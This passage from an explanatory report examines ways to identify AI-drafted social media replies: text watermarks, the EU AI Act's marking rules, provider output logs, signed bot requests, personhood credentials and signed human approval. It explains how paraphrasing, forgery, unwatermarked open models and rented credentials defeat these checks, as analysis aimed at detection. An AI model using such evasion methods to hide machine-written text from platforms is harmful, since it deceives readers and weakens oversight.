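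Changing a quarter of the words in a 20-word reply means changing only five. Reply software can also send each draft to a second model for rewording. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed every detected watermark made with two older methods, one of them Kirchenbauer and colleagues', and 58 of 59 made with SynthID. SynthID's detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

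I would trust the paraphrasing result but treat the rest with some caution. In the same test, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' method detected only 30% of untouched texts, against 98.4% in their original paper, so the texts or settings must have been much less favourable. Other researchers also find that rewording defeats watermarks. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an attack that removed nearly all watermarks that work by favouring particular tokens. Methods that mark the meaning of whole sentences survive paraphrasing better, but they require the model to generate extra text.

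The survey also covers forgery, in which someone adds a provider's pattern to human writing. Watermarks that survive editing tend to be easier to forge, because a forger can also change more of the text without losing the pattern. A political campaign could use forgery to make a real opponent's comment look machine-written. *VOW* (2026), which proposes a method for verifying watermarks, therefore treats a positive result only as evidence that the text matches a provider's key.

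Even a correct match can give the wrong impression of who was speaking. Anthropic says that a request to fix only grammar leaves the watermark in a handful of corrections, often too few to detect, while a translation carries it throughout. If a baker writes a long, heartfelt reply in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation will carry a strong watermark, while a single sentence generated for a spammer will barely carry any. The watermark also contains no information about the user, so it can't show that 15 replies came from one customer.

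An operator who downloads a model instead of using a hosted one controls the software that picks each token, and can leave out any watermark that software would add. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the model itself. *MarkTune* (2025) reports detection close to that of ordinary watermarks, with good resistance to editing and further training.

Other results are less encouraging. The method in *OpenMarkX* (2025) detected 92% of texts at a false-positive rate of 1%, but no more than 37% after the model was trained for another 1,500 steps on mathematics. *OpenStamp* (2026) points out that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the watermark on its responses to instructions while leaving it strong on general text. All of a reply bot's output is responses to instructions. These methods also don't affect models that people downloaded years ago, such as the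 Dolphin model behind the *Digital Yard Signs* network.

### The European duty to mark text

Providers adopted watermarks this year mainly because Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires them to mark generated text in a machine-readable form. The requirement has applied to new systems since August 2, 2026, and the grace period for older ones ended on December 2. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

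The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission says 103 organisations had signed the part for providers by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Neither SpaceXSI, which makes Grok, nor the Chinese company DeepSeek is on the list.

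The Code calls for two layers of marking in most media, signed metadata and a watermark. It accepts a watermark alone for free-form text, which can't carry metadata. It also exempts "very short text", which the law firm Freshfields takes to mean anything under 200 tokens, or about 150 words (*EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026). The 226-word replies in the r/changemyview experiment would need a watermark, but nearly all the other replies described in this report would be exempt. The threshold is sensible because watermarks work badly on short text, but it means the EU's marking duty does very little about automated replies.

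Platforms may not be able to use the detectors. The Code lets providers limit access to verified experts only, for as long as text watermarks remain unreliable. OpenAI accepts applications from researchers and expert organisations, and Anthropic's private preview is for groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers. Neither description mentions social media platforms, although the Code encourages providers to make detection available within those platforms.

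Restricting access to detectors makes it harder for an operator to keep rewording a reply until it passes. But to check replies, a platform would currently need access to every provider's detector and would have to run each one in turn. The Code requires providers to make their detectors work together by February 2, 2027. They could do this through a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, a public signpost in the content, or a shared detector. A signpost would be difficult to include in a tweet for the same reason a watermark is.

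### Asking the provider

A provider could also keep a record of everything its model writes. A platform would send the provider a reply, and the provider would check it against the record and report any match. The smallest record is a hash of each output, a short code computed from the exact text, but adding one comma to the text produces a completely different hash. To find edited copies, the provider has to store the text itself, or many overlapping fragments of it, and search for close matches.

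Comparing a reply with the provider's stored outputs works without changing the model's choice of words, and it can find a lightly edited reply that is too short for a watermark. It also produces accidental matches. A common reply such as "Congrats, well deserved" would match every time. Even if a human reply had only a one in ten billion chance of closely resembling any particular stored text, about 10% of such replies would match at least one text in a store of a billion.

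The provider could reduce accidental matches by checking dates, since a text that Claude wrote an hour before an identical reply appeared is better evidence than one it wrote a year before. A platform could reduce them further by looking up only replies from accounts that already seem suspicious. A popular phrase would still match something recent, though.

The larger drawback of logging is the risk to privacy. The Code allows providers to log outputs as an optional extra, but a log alone doesn't satisfy the duty to mark text. Providers that keep logs must limit them to outputs, protect them, delete them once they are no longer needed, and give users control over the logs' contents. The Code also says it creates no general duty to keep prompts or conversations. These safeguards are reasonable, but operators of fake accounts would be among the first to turn logging off.

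A yes or no about whether a provider's model wrote a public reply reveals fairly little about the person behind it. Telling the platform that one customer generated all 15 replies supporting a road closure would be more useful, because it would expose the fake crowd directly. To do this, the provider would have to link texts to customers, and a government could then demand the name of someone who had used a chatbot to polish an anonymous complaint. Providers already link accounts when they investigate abuse, but letting platforms make such queries routinely would be much harder to justify.

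### Software that signs its requests

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on Web Bot Auth, a way for bots to identify themselves. Meunier and Major (2026), who work at Cloudflare and Google, describe the basic design in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*.

A bot's owner creates a linked pair of keys, one private and one public. The bot signs each request with the private key, and the website verifies the signature with the public key. IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) specifies a line in the request that gives the location of the public keys, and a standard address for the file that holds them. A related draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), adds an agent identifier, which is a machine-readable card with the agent's identity, purpose, keys and how many requests to expect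 from it.

A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who controls the key. A fraudster can create keys too, so the signature alone is no reason to trust the reply. Signatures mainly help a platform build a history for each key. If a signed agent sends 400 unwanted replies, X can block its key, and a replacement key starts with no reputation.

These documents were still drafts in September 2026, so a platform can't yet assume that honest agents sign their requests. The drafts would add little for software that uses X's official API, because X already knows which registered app sent each reply. They would be more useful for agents that work through a browser. For example, X could let a disabled person's signed agent press the reply button and continue to ban unsigned browser automation. But ReplyGuyX could leave out the signature and make its requests look like its customer's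 own.

Content credentials use the same kind of signature to record where a file came from in its metadata, following an industry standard called C2PA. Claude attaches them to supported image files, and OpenAI also uses them for images. A social media reply has no file to attach one to. A posting tool could send the credential separately, containing a hash of the reply, the model's name and the time. The platform would then have to store it and show it beside the reply, and copying the words elsewhere would not copy the credential.

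### Proving that an account belongs to a distinct person

A platform can't use any of these methods to count the distinct people behind its accounts. For that, it needs a personhood credential, which proves digitally that an account holder is a distinct human without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) sets out two requirements. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and nobody should be able to link a person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services share their data.

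In *A Cryptographic Framework for Proof of Personhood*, Choudhuri, Garg and colleagues (2026) begin to work out the cryptography more rigorously. They too assume that trusted authorities issue the credentials and confirm that each holder is unique.

X has to notice if someone registers twice without learning who they are. Usually, the person's phone keeps a secret and combines it with the name of the service to produce a code. The same person always gets the same code for X, so X can refuse a second registration. Reddit receives a different code and can't match it to the one on X. The phone also sends a mathematical proof that its secret belongs to a valid credential, without revealing the secret.

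The best-known deployed system is World ID, from a company co-founded by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. A metal sphere called an Orb scans the person's irises to check that they haven't registered before. Semafor reports that the resulting ID goes into encrypted storage on the person's phone. According to the trade site TechIntelPro, the latest version uses single-use codes called nullifiers and lets people replace their keys or recover a lost ID.

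Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up with World by April 2026, but only about 1.1 million of them were in North America. Tinder was bringing World's checks to the United States after a trial in Japan. Semafor reported that Reddit was also considering World ID, as one of several options. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said in 2025 that the company would need to know whether users were human but would "never want to know your name", according to Biometric Update.

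Renting credentials is the most obvious way around such a system. If people rented theirs out for $10 a month, an operator with 200,000 accounts would have to pay $2 million a month, which should end most bulk spam. But the operator of the 15 fake residents would pay only $150, on top of the $120 for X Premium. A personhood credential therefore protects much better against a huge botnet than against someone trying to influence a town council.

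Theft is harder to notice than with an ordinary account. If a thief copies the secret from someone's phone, the privacy protections also hide where the thief uses it. The owner might find out only when a service refuses to register them because their code is already in use. Letting owners replace their keys helps, provided the thief can't pass as the owner during recovery.

Some people can't or won't get a credential. The Orb doesn't scan people who appear to be under 18, and many adults live nowhere near one, have no suitable phone or don't want a company to scan their eyes. If X hid replies by people without a World ID today, it would hide those of nearly everyone in North America.

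A single issuer could also refuse someone a credential or cancel one they already have, and a corrupt issuer could create credentials for people who don't exist. Axios quotes analysts who called World's programme "problematic on many levels" because of concerns about security and governance. Having several issuers reduces dependence on any one of them, but then someone can collect a credential from each, and a platform that accepts five issuers might count the same person five times.

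A platform could allow several accounts per person and ask the user's phone for a new code for each thread. If one person used 15 accounts to support the road closure, all 15 would produce the same code, and X could count them as one opinion. The visible share of support would then fall from 60% to 42%. The codes for the next thread would be different, so X couldn't use them to connect the accounts elsewhere. This would protect the count without requiring anyone to give up a pseudonym, and I think it is a better use of personhood credentials than a badge on every profile.

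### Proving that a person approved a reply

A personhood credential has the same weakness as X's liveness checks, because its owner can turn on reply software after getting it. Proof that a person approved a reply has to cover that particular reply.

The identity company Okta and the software company Vercel are working with World on tools to verify that a human approved certain actions by an AI system, according to Axios. For replies, a user's phone could show the draft under the post it answers. The user would approve it with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone would sign the exact text, the post's ID and the time. If the software then changed a word or sent the text to someone else, the signature would no longer match.

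The person may still approve everything without reading it. At five seconds each, 1,000 approvals would take about 83 minutes and cost $21 at the $15 an hour assumed earlier, raising the total cost of 1,000 replies from $9 to about $30. That might stop someone who earns almost nothing from the replies, but not someone who makes $30 on a single sale. A platform could notice that someone approved forty drafts in three minutes, but it couldn't know how carefully a slower person had read them.

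Requiring a fingerprint for every reply, even a "happy birthday", would also be a nuisance. The check makes more sense for accounts that use drafting software or reply to many strangers.

### One reply from draft to label

These methods could work together, although no platform has built such a system. Suppose the founder of the rota app uses a drafting tool, which finds the baker's post and prompts Claude for a reply. Claude writes, "We ended up building a little rota app so everyone knew the plan." The reply carries a watermark but is far too short for anyone to detect the watermark.

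The tool therefore adds a signed record that Claude drafted the reply. The founder's phone shows the baker's post with the draft below it, and the founder approves the draft. The phone signs the approval and uses the founder's personhood credential to add a code for this thread. The tool signs the whole request and sends it to X.

X verifies the signatures and checks that no other account has used the same code in the thread. It then publishes the reply with a label such as "Drafted with AI, approved by the account holder". The baker can open the label to see which tool sent the reply. X still has to decide whether the reply is spam, since an accurately labeled reply can still be an unwanted advertisement.

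If the founder leaves the tool running overnight, its next reply arrives without an approval. X can label that reply "Automated" or reject it because the recipient never asked for it. If the founder tries to use a second account to pose as a satisfied customer in the thread, that account produces the same thread code as the first. X can then count the two accounts as one person or require the founder to disclose the connection.

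A dishonest operator wouldn't use the tool. They could generate replies with an open model and post them unsigned through ordinary browsers. Those replies would carry no marks, just like unsigned replies from real people, such as teenagers or people who dislike iris scans.

An unmarked reply should therefore count as being of unknown origin. Suppose 20 of 1,000 replies are automated, all from watermarked models, and a detector catches 7% of them, as in the earlier estimate for 20-token replies. Among the replies without a detected mark, the automated share falls only from 2% to about 1.9%. In a busy thread where 29% of replies are automated, it falls to about 27%. In both cases, a "human-written" badge on unmarked replies would mislead readers, and it would most help operators who had removed their marks.

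A missing mark could become more informative if nearly all honest software signed its replies and nearly everyone could get a credential. A platform might then reasonably rank an unmarked reply lower if it came from a new account that had answered 40 strangers in ten minutes. Even then, the fast replies to strangers would be better evidence than the missing mark. A missing mark should have no consequences for an ordinary person who replies twice a week.
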